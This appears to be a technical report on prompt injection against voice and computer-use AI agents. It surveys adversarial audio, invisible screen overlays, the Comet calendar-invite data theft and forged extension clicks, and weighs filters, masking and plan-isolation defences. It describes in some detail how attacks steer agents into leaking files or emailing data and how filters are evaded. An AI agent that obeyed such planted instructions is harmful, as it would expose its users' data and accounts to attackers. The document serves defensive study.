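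The attacker needs a copy of the target model or a closely related one. They use it to adjust an ordinary recording until the target model tends to begin its reply with words the attacker chose, whatever the user asked. The model then continues as if those words expressed the user's wishes. The changes to the recording resemble room echo. Chen and colleagues measured the distortion with signal statistics but ran no listening tests, so it is unclear how often people would notice it.

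Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing a request to misusing tools. The attacks' average success rate for each kind ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests not used to prepare the recordings. SpeechGPT, a 2023 model, was an exception at 15% to 42%. They attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 sound units, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustment.

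Three of the models could use tools. The altered recordings made them search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. One of them, Voxtral-Mini, emailed the calendar in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user to confirm first.

Chen and colleagues then sent three commercial agents only recordings that had already worked on a local model. Tool misuse succeeded in 58% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 41% on Mistral's Voxtral Small. These rates measure how often an attack that works on one model also works on another, so an attacker's overall success rate would probably be lower. According to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, the team told both companies before publishing, and Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

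Anyone can download close versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. To attack Voxtral Small, Chen and colleagues prepared the recordings on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. They report that attacks still transfer poorly between model families. A developer who builds on an open-weight model therefore gives attackers a copy on which to prepare attacks, while a closed model with no public relative is harder to attack this way.

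The 13 models date from 2023 to 2025, and Chen and colleagues did not test finished products such as phones or smart speakers. They found that an attack can work even when only a short passage of a long recording is altered. An attack that made one small model act as if it couldn't hear succeeded 97% of the time with 15 seconds altered in a one-minute clip, and 58% of the time with 15 seconds altered in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89%. A filter that samples only the opening of a voicemail could miss the altered passage.

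### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tried five defences. The simplest was a prompt with an instruction to ignore injected commands and examples of one normal and one hijacked exchange. For most kinds of misbehaviour, it lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points.

With self-reflection, the model replies and then judges whether its reply fits the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless exchanges. It worked better on overtly malicious replies, but caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse a request or say it couldn't hear, which look like ordinary failures.

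Another defence, masking, detects attacks by hiding part of the sound from the model and measuring how much the model's predictions change. When tuned so that its two error rates were equal, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless clips, depending on how much of the sound it hid.

One defense distorts the sound, for instance by filtering or resampling it, and compares the model's predictions before and after. It did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues think the echo-like changes survive such distortion. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes related methods, such as adding random noise or suppressing the neurons most sensitive to an attack. Those methods target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, so they may not work against a third party's recording.

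The best detector looked inside the model at its attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input while writing a reply. AudioHijack shifts attention from the user's request to the recording. The detector measures the shift as

D = W_data − W_ctx

where W_data is the attention on the recording and W_ctx the attention on the user's request, across all the model's layers. A simple classifier trained on these differences caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

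Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the detector and shifts attention less strongly. The detector's catch rate fell to 69%, but the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which developers usually don't have when they use a closed model through an API.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. The share of its alarms that are true is

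pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of clips that are poisoned, T the true positive rate (the share of poisoned clips it catches) and F the false positive rate.

Suppose one clip in 1,000 is poisoned. Self-reflection would wrongly flag about 40 of the 999 harmless clips (999 × 0.04) and have a 28% chance of catching the poisoned one. On average, about 0.7% of alarms would be true (0.28 of 40.24). Someone investigating every alarm would check about 144 for each attack found, and 72% of attacks would still get through. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.03%.

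The attention detector has the same problem. If half the clips in its test were poisoned, its figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.9%. At that rate, if only one clip in 1,000 were poisoned, it would raise about 20 alarms per 1,000 clips, and only about 5% of them would be correct.

Alarms are more likely to be correct during an active attack. If one clip in ten is poisoned, 44% of self-reflection's alarms are correct. When poisoned clips are rarer, an alarm is too weak a reason to delete the supplier's voicemail, but it could justify a less disruptive step, such as withholding the email tool while the agent writes the summary.

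### Commands played over a live conversation

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker plays a disguised command while the user is talking. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. Some of the disguises are old. In 2017, DolphinAttack carried spoken commands on ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone can convert back into a usable signal. Attacks of that period mainly targeted separate speech recognisers and usually assumed a quiet room. Liu and colleagues also distorted speech until it resembled noise, and used languages or dialects that the user might not understand.

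Across 11 models in a simulated tool environment, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average and 69% on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it correctly followed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, so its low rate may reflect poor understanding more than good security. The study didn't include GPT-Live or Gemini 4.

Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers who didn't know when an attack would come. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the user asked about the weather and a travel route, and the phone also texted the user's live location to the attacker.

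The CADV defence splits incoming sound into a dominant voice and a weaker track, checks whether the two seem to come from different speakers, and transcribes the weaker track. It blocks the input only if the weaker track is loud enough, appears to come from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. Users don't need to register their voices.

CADV cut the average attack success rate from 49% to 14%. The success rate of high-frequency commands fell from 71% to 2%, but DolphinAttack still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 82%. The false alarm rate depended on the background noise. CADV flagged none of 200 harmless requests mixed with noise from a public station, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking.

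CADV can also fail if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice. It would probably miss AudioHijack too, because adding an echo-like signal to a single recording doesn't create a second speaker.

### Filtering while the conversation runs

Filtering delays matter more on a live call than for a voicemail because the caller is waiting for a reply. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) estimates that a cascade starts speaking after about 0.9 seconds if its stages overlap, or 1.6 seconds if each stage waits for the previous one to finish. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, so running it before every reply would more than double the 0.9-second wait.

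Developers should measure that wait from the caller's end. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three designs in 77 simulated calls each. Two common software frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit, understated the listener's wait by 9% and 22%.

With OpenAI's Realtime API, the model can start to answer before the transcript of the caller's words arrives, so a filter that checks the transcript may be too late to prevent the answer. If a developer turns off automatic responses, the API still detects the end of each turn, but the model does not respond until the developer's code has checked the transcript and requested a reply.

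GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, so it has no such clear pause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. It can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

A filter can also check the agent's reply before the caller hears it. OpenAI's software for realtime agents checks the reply's transcript every 100 characters by default. The model usually produces text faster than the agent can speak it, so the software can often stop an unsafe sentence in time.

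Such a filter must keep pace with the model. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay when a filter checks a reply in chunks. If the model stops during each check, M checks of D seconds each add MD seconds. The average reply in the study had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds, for a total of 0.58 seconds. If the model writes the next chunk while the filter checks the last one, the added delay is

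(M − 1) × max(0, D − t) + D

where t is the time the model needs to write a chunk. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds, so a 36-millisecond check always finishes in time. Only the final check adds any delay. If each check took 300 milliseconds, the filter would fall another 100 milliseconds behind with almost every chunk, and the total delay would reach 1.8 seconds.

A filter can flag harmful replies sooner by predicting how they will continue. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) generated several possible endings for partial replies, scored how harmful they were, and trained a filter to predict the average score. Of 813 unsafe replies, their largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence marked unsafe, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. On the same number of unsafe replies from the same benchmark, ToRA, a newer filter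 from *Run One, Get Two* (2026), caught 83.6% at a setting that allowed 5% false alarms, with a median delay of five tokens.

These filters look for harmful text, though. A hijacked agent might say only "I've sent the summary", which would pass even if the summary had gone to an attacker.

Filters on incoming sound can also fall behind. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) tested a filter that passes on only the caller's voice. In the test, 32 simulated callers streamed recorded calls into running agents at the same time, and the filter added just 10 milliseconds of delay on an ordinary processor. It also let the agent detect when the caller had finished speaking, even if someone else was still talking.

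The same filter performed much worse in a set-up where it ran on a separate server. The agent's software waited up to 40 milliseconds for each piece of filtered sound and used the unfiltered version if it hadn't arrived by then. In one call, most of the filtered sound arrived too late. A third of the audio went through unfiltered, and 126 words from other people reached the speech recogniser. Only one such word got through when the testers took the sound directly from the server.

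If a check hasn't finished, letting the sound through keeps the conversation going, but a tool call should wait by default. GPT-Live can keep talking in the meantime, and OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application. In the Spanish phone tests, a tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in every design, so a filter that runs during a lookup may add no wait. The agent could safely look up an invoice in the firm's own records while the filter runs. A web search, an email or a payment should wait for the filter's result, because each can send information or money outside the firm.

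## Filtering screenshots and web pages

A computer-use agent reads everything on the screen, including the parts that strangers wrote. Suppose the owner of the invoice firm asks an agent to answer the morning's email. The screenshot shows the mail program's buttons, the suppliers' messages and perhaps an advertisement, and the model receives all of it as one picture. Prompt injection through on-screen content is called visual prompt injection.

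The simplest attacks use ordinary text. An attacker sends an email, posts a review or puts up a pop-up, and the agent reads it while working. On a phone, the text can also arrive in an advertisement, since apps contain a lot of third-party material, as *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (2025) points out. Other attacks exploit differences between what people see and what a model detects. The text may be too faint for people to notice, or small changes to the pixels may steer the model without forming any words. Another app on the phone can draw an overlay, a transparent layer that the screenshot captures along with the content underneath.

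### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task and leaves it unattended. The attacker's instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three sites, in a chat message on Messenger, or in an email. A person would easily notice most of these instructions. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked for or how the agent works, and doesn't need to break into the site.

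Cao and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, which controlled a whole computer, and Browser Use, an open-source agent confined to the browser. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the attacker's task, then the percentage in which it completed it.

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 39 / 37 |
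| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | 100 / 88 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 49 | 67 / 60 | 45 / 40 |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 84 | 87 / 73 | 57 / 47 |
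| Browser Use, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 74 | 98 / 86 | 100 / 88 | 63 / 53 | 50 / 30 |
| Browser Use, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 83 | 80 / 70 | 57 / 42 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rates of Anthropic's agent to its built-in protections against injection. However, the two agents faced different test cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. With Sonnet 3.7 on Messenger, the attack succeeded more often against the protected agent (46%) than against the unprotected one (17%).

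An attack worked better when it resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in 17% when the user asked only for a summary. The pop-ups on the BBC site were more out of place, and Sonnet 3.5 recognised about two-thirds of them as attacks. Each of the two Claude models recognised fewer than 16% of the email attacks.

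Moving the hostile message from the top of the inbox to the bottom made Sonnet 3.5 more vulnerable and Sonnet 3.7 less so. A filter therefore has to check every screenshot, since the first may be harmless. Cao and colleagues also added a warning to each model's system prompt, which made the models less vulnerable on some sites and more vulnerable on others. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models are less vulnerable than the measured rates suggest.

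### Text that people can't see

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested five open-source agents that control an Android phone from a PC. The attacker used an ordinary app on the phone, with permission to draw over other apps, to cover the screen with text at 2% to 20% opacity. People generally can't see text below about 5%. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every opacity level.

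The test sentence was "This is a line of text", so these trials measured whether the models could read faint text, not whether they would follow instructions in it. In a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues got one agent, AppAgent, to follow a faint notice telling it to wait three seconds before its next screenshot, but they give no success rate.

An attacker can also hide a command in the corners of a phone's screen. Many phones have rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels that the casing covers. All five agents read a command placed there.

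An attacker can also change the screenshot after the phone takes it. Four of the five agents saved each screenshot to storage that other apps could use, and the PC collected it 50 to 500 milliseconds later. The hostile app altered the screenshot in time in at least 19 of 20 trials. The fifth agent, MobA, sends the screenshot straight to the PC without saving it, which prevents this attack with little overhead. In another test, Zhang and colleagues hid a WeChat icon in a picture's colour values without changing its brightness. The picture looked plain white to a person, but the models identified the icon.

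Some overlays contain no instructions. When an agent opened WeChat, the hostile app covered it with a fake login page. All five agents typed the user's password into the fake page in all 20 trials.

All of these tests require a hostile app on the phone, although Zhang and colleagues warn that a doctored picture could also arrive through a messaging app. They didn't test iPhones or phone makers' built-in agents.

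### PleaseFix and Perplexity Comet

In March 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) disclosed PleaseFix, a group of flaws in browser agents including Perplexity's Comet. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that begins with a calendar invitation. The invitation looked normal at the top, but it contained instructions disguised as a button and a system message below a long stretch of empty lines, where few people would scroll.

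When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, Comet followed the instructions to the attacker's website. The site directed it to the user's files, where it opened one containing passwords. Comet then sent the file's contents to the attacker by visiting a web address that included them. In one version, Comet warned the user only after sending the data. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

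Zenity reported the flaw in October 2025. Perplexity's first fix, in January 2026, stopped the agent from opening addresses that begin with file://, the usual prefix for files on the user's own computer. Four days later, Zenity found that the agent would still open them if another prefix was added in front. Perplexity issued a second fix, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked. The block is in the browser's code, so the model can't lift it, whatever text a page contains. A user can still open local files by hand.

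A related attack took over the user's account with 1Password, a password manager. According to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*, Perplexity added a setting that turns the agent off on sensitive sites, and 1Password has a setting called "Ask before filling". Users often have to enable such protections themselves, and The Decoder reported that the default configuration was still exposed.

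### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

In July, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Another extension with access to claude.ai can fake a click without putting any hostile text on the screen, and Claude for Chrome accepts the click as the user's. The click starts one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

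Anthropic had introduced the list of nine tasks in May, after LayerX showed that another extension could give Claude any prompt, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this fix limited the requests extensions could send but didn't restrict which extensions could send them.

The Hacker News (2026) examined the code of version 1.0.80 and confirmed that the flaw remained. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task runs without a prompt. Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, and it had not released a patch by 14 July.

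Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects clicks generated by a script, which the browser already labels as such. A screenshot filter wouldn't help, because the prompt Claude receives is Anthropic's own. Until a fix arrives, users can turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions that can change claude.ai. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

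### Restricting what the agent captures

The most dependable way to filter material is to keep the agent from capturing or opening it. The invoice firm could limit its agent to screenshots of the accounting program's window, rather than the whole desktop, and to the sites it needs for invoices.

Restricting which sites an agent can open also protects data elsewhere in the browser. If the agent can't open the firm's bank site, it can't be tricked into copying the balance. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy, but an agent that can read both sites can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study from early that year, in which a hostile instruction on one page could make four of the seven browser agents tested read data from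 another site.

Restricting an agent to permitted sites takes more work for some tasks because they need several sites. An agent that compares prices may need dozens, and someone has to approve each one. The restriction also doesn't stop hostile text on a permitted site. The PleaseFix invitation, for example, was in the calendar that the user had asked Comet to open.

An adaptive attacker will look for another way to reach the blocked material, as Zenity did four days after Comet's first fix. That fix blocked a specific address format. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the new format too, without anyone having to anticipate it.

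Capturing a single window can leave out an overlay that another app draws on top, if the operating system records each window separately. This method wouldn't expose the fake WeChat login, because the fake page would be the window in front. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the agent a list of apps to expect for each task and checking which app is in front before and after each action. Checks on whether the screen has changed since the agent last looked belong with the checks on clicks.

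Software can also black out the parts of a screenshot that the phone's casing hides. For a corner with a radius of R pixels, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top edge has a width of

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, the corner radius R is 132 pixels, so the casing hides about 77 pixels at a distance of 12 pixels from the edge. Blacking out the hidden pixels has almost no downside, since the user can't see them. The software needs the right measurements for each phone and must also black out the camera cut-out.

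### Masking private data

Many agents send screenshots to a model on someone else's servers. A program on the user's device can cover private details first. For the invoice firm, it might hide customers' card numbers and the bank balance but leave the supplier's name and the amount due. If the agent has to type a hidden number, the program can show the model a label such as "account 1" and insert the real number locally.

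Masking limits what a hijacked agent can reveal and what the model's provider receives, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to obey a hostile instruction. Neither VPI-Bench nor the Android study tests masking, so the argument for it is based on how it works rather than on a measured drop in attacks.

The main drawback of masking is that the agent makes more mistakes. If it can't see the last digits of an account number, it can't tell two similar suppliers apart. Masking can also miss sensitive content. Card numbers have a recognisable format, but a confidential contract looks like any other page of text. An attacker who knew about the mask could ask for the contract instead, or tell the agent to read a file through the command line, where screenshot masking doesn't apply.

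The program has to mask each screenshot before anything saves it. Otherwise, an agent built like the four that Zhang and colleagues tampered with would leave an unmasked copy in shared storage. Typed text needs separate protection, because in the same study a hostile app with accessibility permission read what all five agents typed in every trial. Android's accessibility functions, which support screen readers, can pass on even the contents of password fields.

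### Reading text out of the image

A filter can also convert the picture into text and use a classifier to check that text for injected instructions. As with speech transcripts, the filter and the agent may not read the same thing. OCR software designed for scanned documents could easily miss a line of text at 3% opacity that GPT-4o can read.

Zhang and colleagues recommend raising the picture's contrast first, though they describe this as partial protection. Black text at 3% opacity makes a white background only about 8 steps darker on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying differences in brightness by ten widens the gap to about 77 steps, which a text reader should be able to detect. The same change would ruin photographs and shaded buttons, so the filter should apply it only to a copy of the agent's picture. Changing the brightness wouldn't reveal an image hidden only in the colours,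 which need the same treatment separately.

Even when the filter can read the words, rewording can keep it from recognising them as an attack, just as it can with a transcript filter. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the researchers wrote some of the instructions in Hebrew because these got past Comet's safeguards more easily. They also avoided words such as "password" and presented the search for the file as a treasure hunt.

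Zenity also split the attack between the invitation, which only sent Comet to a website, and the website, which contained the rest. A classifier that reads one screen at a time might find each part harmless. Zenity practised on its own accounts until the attack worked reliably. A real attacker who did the same would need only one attempt on the victim. A filter's score on a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence of how it would do against someone who prepares like this.

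False alarms add up quickly, because an agent may take a new screenshot after every action. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step task is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

In practice, successive screenshots look alike, so the errors would cluster and affect fewer tasks. But ordinary work email is also full of instructions, and a strict classifier may flag a supplier's message that says "please use the new form attached".

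### Comparing the picture with the page's code

A program can compare the screenshot with the web page's code, or with an app's structured description of its interface. Text that appears only in the screenshot may come from an overlay or altered pixels, while text that appears only in the code or description may be there to influence an agent that reads it.

The comparison could have helped against PleaseFix. Comet gives each button on a page an internal number, and Zenity typed text resembling one of these numbered buttons into the invitation's description. An agent that accepts only buttons from the browser's own list would not have pressed the fake one, though it might still have followed the written instruction to visit the website.

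A separate program has to compare the screenshot with the app's structured description. MobA gives its model both, but the agent still read the faint text and the text in the corners, and it typed the password into the fake login page.

Scanned invoices and advertisements contain words that the page's code doesn't, so the check would raise false alarms on them. Software that draws its own graphics may provide nothing to compare. More seriously, a web attacker can easily pass the check by writing the instruction as normal page text. In VPI-Bench, the hostile instructions appear in both the picture and the code, so the two match. The fake WeChat page would probably pass too, because it is a real window that belongs to another app.

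### Inspecting content before the main model sees it

A developer can have a second model check the whole screenshot or page before the main model sees it, rather than relying on extracted text. The second model can block the content, remove part of it or warn the main model. Because it can consider layout as well as words, it may notice something like a "system message" in the middle of an email. However, it adds a delay and a charge to every step, and if it runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the screen's contents. The same injected text may fool the second model too, so it should have no tools and return only a verdict.

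Anthropic has published results with and without such safeguards, though the safeguards also include measures other than screening. It tested its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

*Prompt Injection Robustness* includes figures from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. They come from a different test than the Opus 4.5 figures, so the rates aren't comparable.

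| Model in a browser | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The safeguards stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview resisted attacks better without safeguards than Opus 4.6 did with them, so the improvement in the model mattered more than the filter. In tests that used the whole screen, a single attempt succeeded about 0.4% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with 18% to 20% against Opus 4.6.

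Filters help less against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that across 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, since a rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 independent scenarios about 5% of the time. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that isn't limited to screens, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

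These figures apply to Claude, and other browser agents may do worse. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. A firm choosing an agent should ask for results on the exact product and safeguards it will use.

Given Opus 5's results, a firm could reasonably let an agent read suppliers' emails without a person watching. Letting the same agent pay those suppliers is riskier, because an attacker can send thousands of emails and needs only one to work. If a filter flags an email, the agent can still extract the invoice number and amount while the software blocks it from sending messages or making payments. Even an agent with a fixed plan can take a wrong branch because of content on a page, so the owner should check the amount and bank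 details against the firm's own records before releasing the money.

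## Fixing the plan before the agent looks at the screen

Any filter can miss an attack, so some designs assume that hostile text will reach a model and limit what that model can do. They split the agent in two. A planner decides on the steps from the user's request, without ever seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions the planner wrote in advance, but it can't change the steps. Researchers call this second model quarantined because anything it reads may come from an attacker.

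The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split for text-based assistants in 2023. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, applied it to agents that call named functions. In CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before the agent reads any outside data, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. In Fides, the planner writes one step at a time. Fides stores each result under a label and hides the contents, so the planner can pass an email address to the next step without reading it.

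CaMeL can also tag each value with its origin and permitted readers, so a rule can block an email that would send a confidential file to an outsider. Such a rule needs actions with a fixed meaning, but the effect of click(640, 60) depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore left these rules out of CaMeL-NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"), their adaptation of CaMeL to computer use.

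### One plan with many branches

The planner in CaMeL-NOVA has to work blind. A one-sentence request doesn't tell it whether the browser is open, whether the user has logged in or whether a cookie notice covers the page. It therefore writes steps for every situation it expects, and each part of the plan goes through three stages:

- **Observe:** The quarantined model describes the screen.
- **Verify:** A separate model call compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, which works as a yes-or-no check.
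- **Act:** The interpreter takes the branch that matches the answer, and clicks or types.

A short plan for downloading a supplier's March invoice might look like this:

```
 1  screen = describe_screen("Which page is open?")
 2  if verify(screen, "The supplier's invoice list is open") != OK:
 3      open_address(SUPPLIER_INVOICE_LIST)
 4      screen = describe_screen("What does the page show?")
 5  if verify(screen, "A cookie notice covers the page") == OK:
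 6      button = find("the button that rejects optional cookies")
 7      if button exists: click(button)
 8  screen = describe_screen("Which invoices does the page list?")
 9  if verify(screen, "The list includes the March invoice") != OK:
10      stop("No March invoice found")
11  link = find("the download link for the March invoice")
12  if link is missing: stop("No download link found")
13  click(link)
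14  screen = describe_screen("Has a download finished?")
15  if verify(screen, "The March invoice has downloaded") == OK:
16      finish("Invoice downloaded")
17  else: stop("Could not confirm the download")
```

The planner writes all 17 lines before the agent takes its first screenshot. When the interpreter reaches line 11, the quarantined model returns the coordinates of the link, and line 13 uses them. The planner never receives the coordinates or the page's contents.

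Real plans are much longer because they contain many fallbacks. If a search for a button fails, the plan may try other descriptions of the button, or look for it in the page's structured description instead of the screenshot. Foerster and colleagues compared the average plan with plans for the AgentDojo tests.

| Average per plan | Named functions (AgentDojo) | Screen control, basic instructions | Screen control, CaMeL-NOVA |
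|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they are still worth writing. On 60 tasks that a small model could do without protection, plans written from basic instructions succeeded on 11 within three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA's plans succeeded on 35. Much of the improvement comes from standard routines, such as dismissing cookie notices, that the researchers wrote into the planner's instructions once for all tasks.

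### How much ability the agent keeps

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's performance by up to 19%. For both figures, a task counts as done if any one of several attempts succeeds.

The 57% refers to 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in a single unprotected attempt. With CaMeL-NOVA, Claude completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first. If every task had the same 28.4% chance and the attempts were independent, five attempts would be enough for

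1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 81%

of the tasks. The measured figure is lower because some tasks fail every time.

A score over several attempts is an upper bound on performance in real use because it assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. The benchmark can check answers with a script and reset the computer, but the invoice firm can do neither, and a failed attempt may already have sent an email. CaMeL-NOVA's planner can write several plans in parallel. A program that picked the best one before running it could recover some of the difference between this score and the single-attempt score, but nobody has yet shown such a program working.

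The 19% relative gain needs even more care because it compares one unprotected attempt by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, with three attempts using CaMeL-NOVA. The scores were 24.4% and 29.0%, and both include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check and counts as successes. On the other 339 tasks, the model did slightly worse with protection when it had only one attempt at each, completing 51 instead of 60.

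The planner matters more than the model that reads the screen. Success rates with three very different screen-reading models were within 3.3 percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks. In a comparison of planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 within five attempts, while the weakest planners completed 4.

Later tests on newer models were less encouraging. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran Foerster's system on 36 OSWorld tasks. It completed 8.3%, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, measured 13.17% against 55.12% on 400 website tasks. Both teams used their own set-ups and weaker planners than GPT-6 Astra. A better planner might do better, but a firm shouldn't expect 57% from a single run.

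CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history. That version also had to show the planner the yes-or-no answers so it could choose a branch. The researchers capped how often the planner could query the same result, to stop it from piecing together the screen's contents one answer at a time.

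### What control-flow integrity leaves open

CaMeL-NOVA provides control-flow integrity, a guarantee that untrusted input cannot add or reorder steps in the agent's plan. The invoice plan contains no step that sends an email, so text on the supplier's site cannot make the agent send one, even if the quarantined model treats everything an attacker writes as true.

The guarantee doesn't cover the answers the plan depends on. Suppose a banner on the supplier's site causes the quarantined model to identify "Export full history" as the download link. Line 11 then returns the wrong coordinates, and line 13 clicks them, as the plan specifies.

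In branch steering, the attacker misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so that the agent follows a branch that the plan permits but that is harmful in this case. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Nearly every web plan has a step for cookie notices, so an attacker can count on it. The agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's page.

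Line 9 of the invoice plan might catch the problem, because the new page isn't the supplier's list. But an attacker could copy the list and offer an invoice with changed bank details, and the plan would finish normally. Limiting which sites the browser may open would stop this version of the attack. Seip and colleagues point out that restricting the quarantined model to short answers doesn't solve the problem, since a single yes or no can select the harmful branch.

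The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another site or make its task fail. The attacker can divert a payment only if the plan already includes one, the user is logged in, and at least two false answers fit together, such as one for the payee field and one for the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. An owner can therefore lower the risk by giving separate tasks separate plans, so that, for example, the plan for collecting invoices has no payment step.

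#### The two redundancy checks

Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of checking the quarantined model's answers. The first, DOM Consistency, has another model compare each answer with the page's underlying code. The second, Multi-Modal Consensus, adds an independent model that reviews the screenshot, the answer and the instruction. If either check flags a possible attack, the agent stops.

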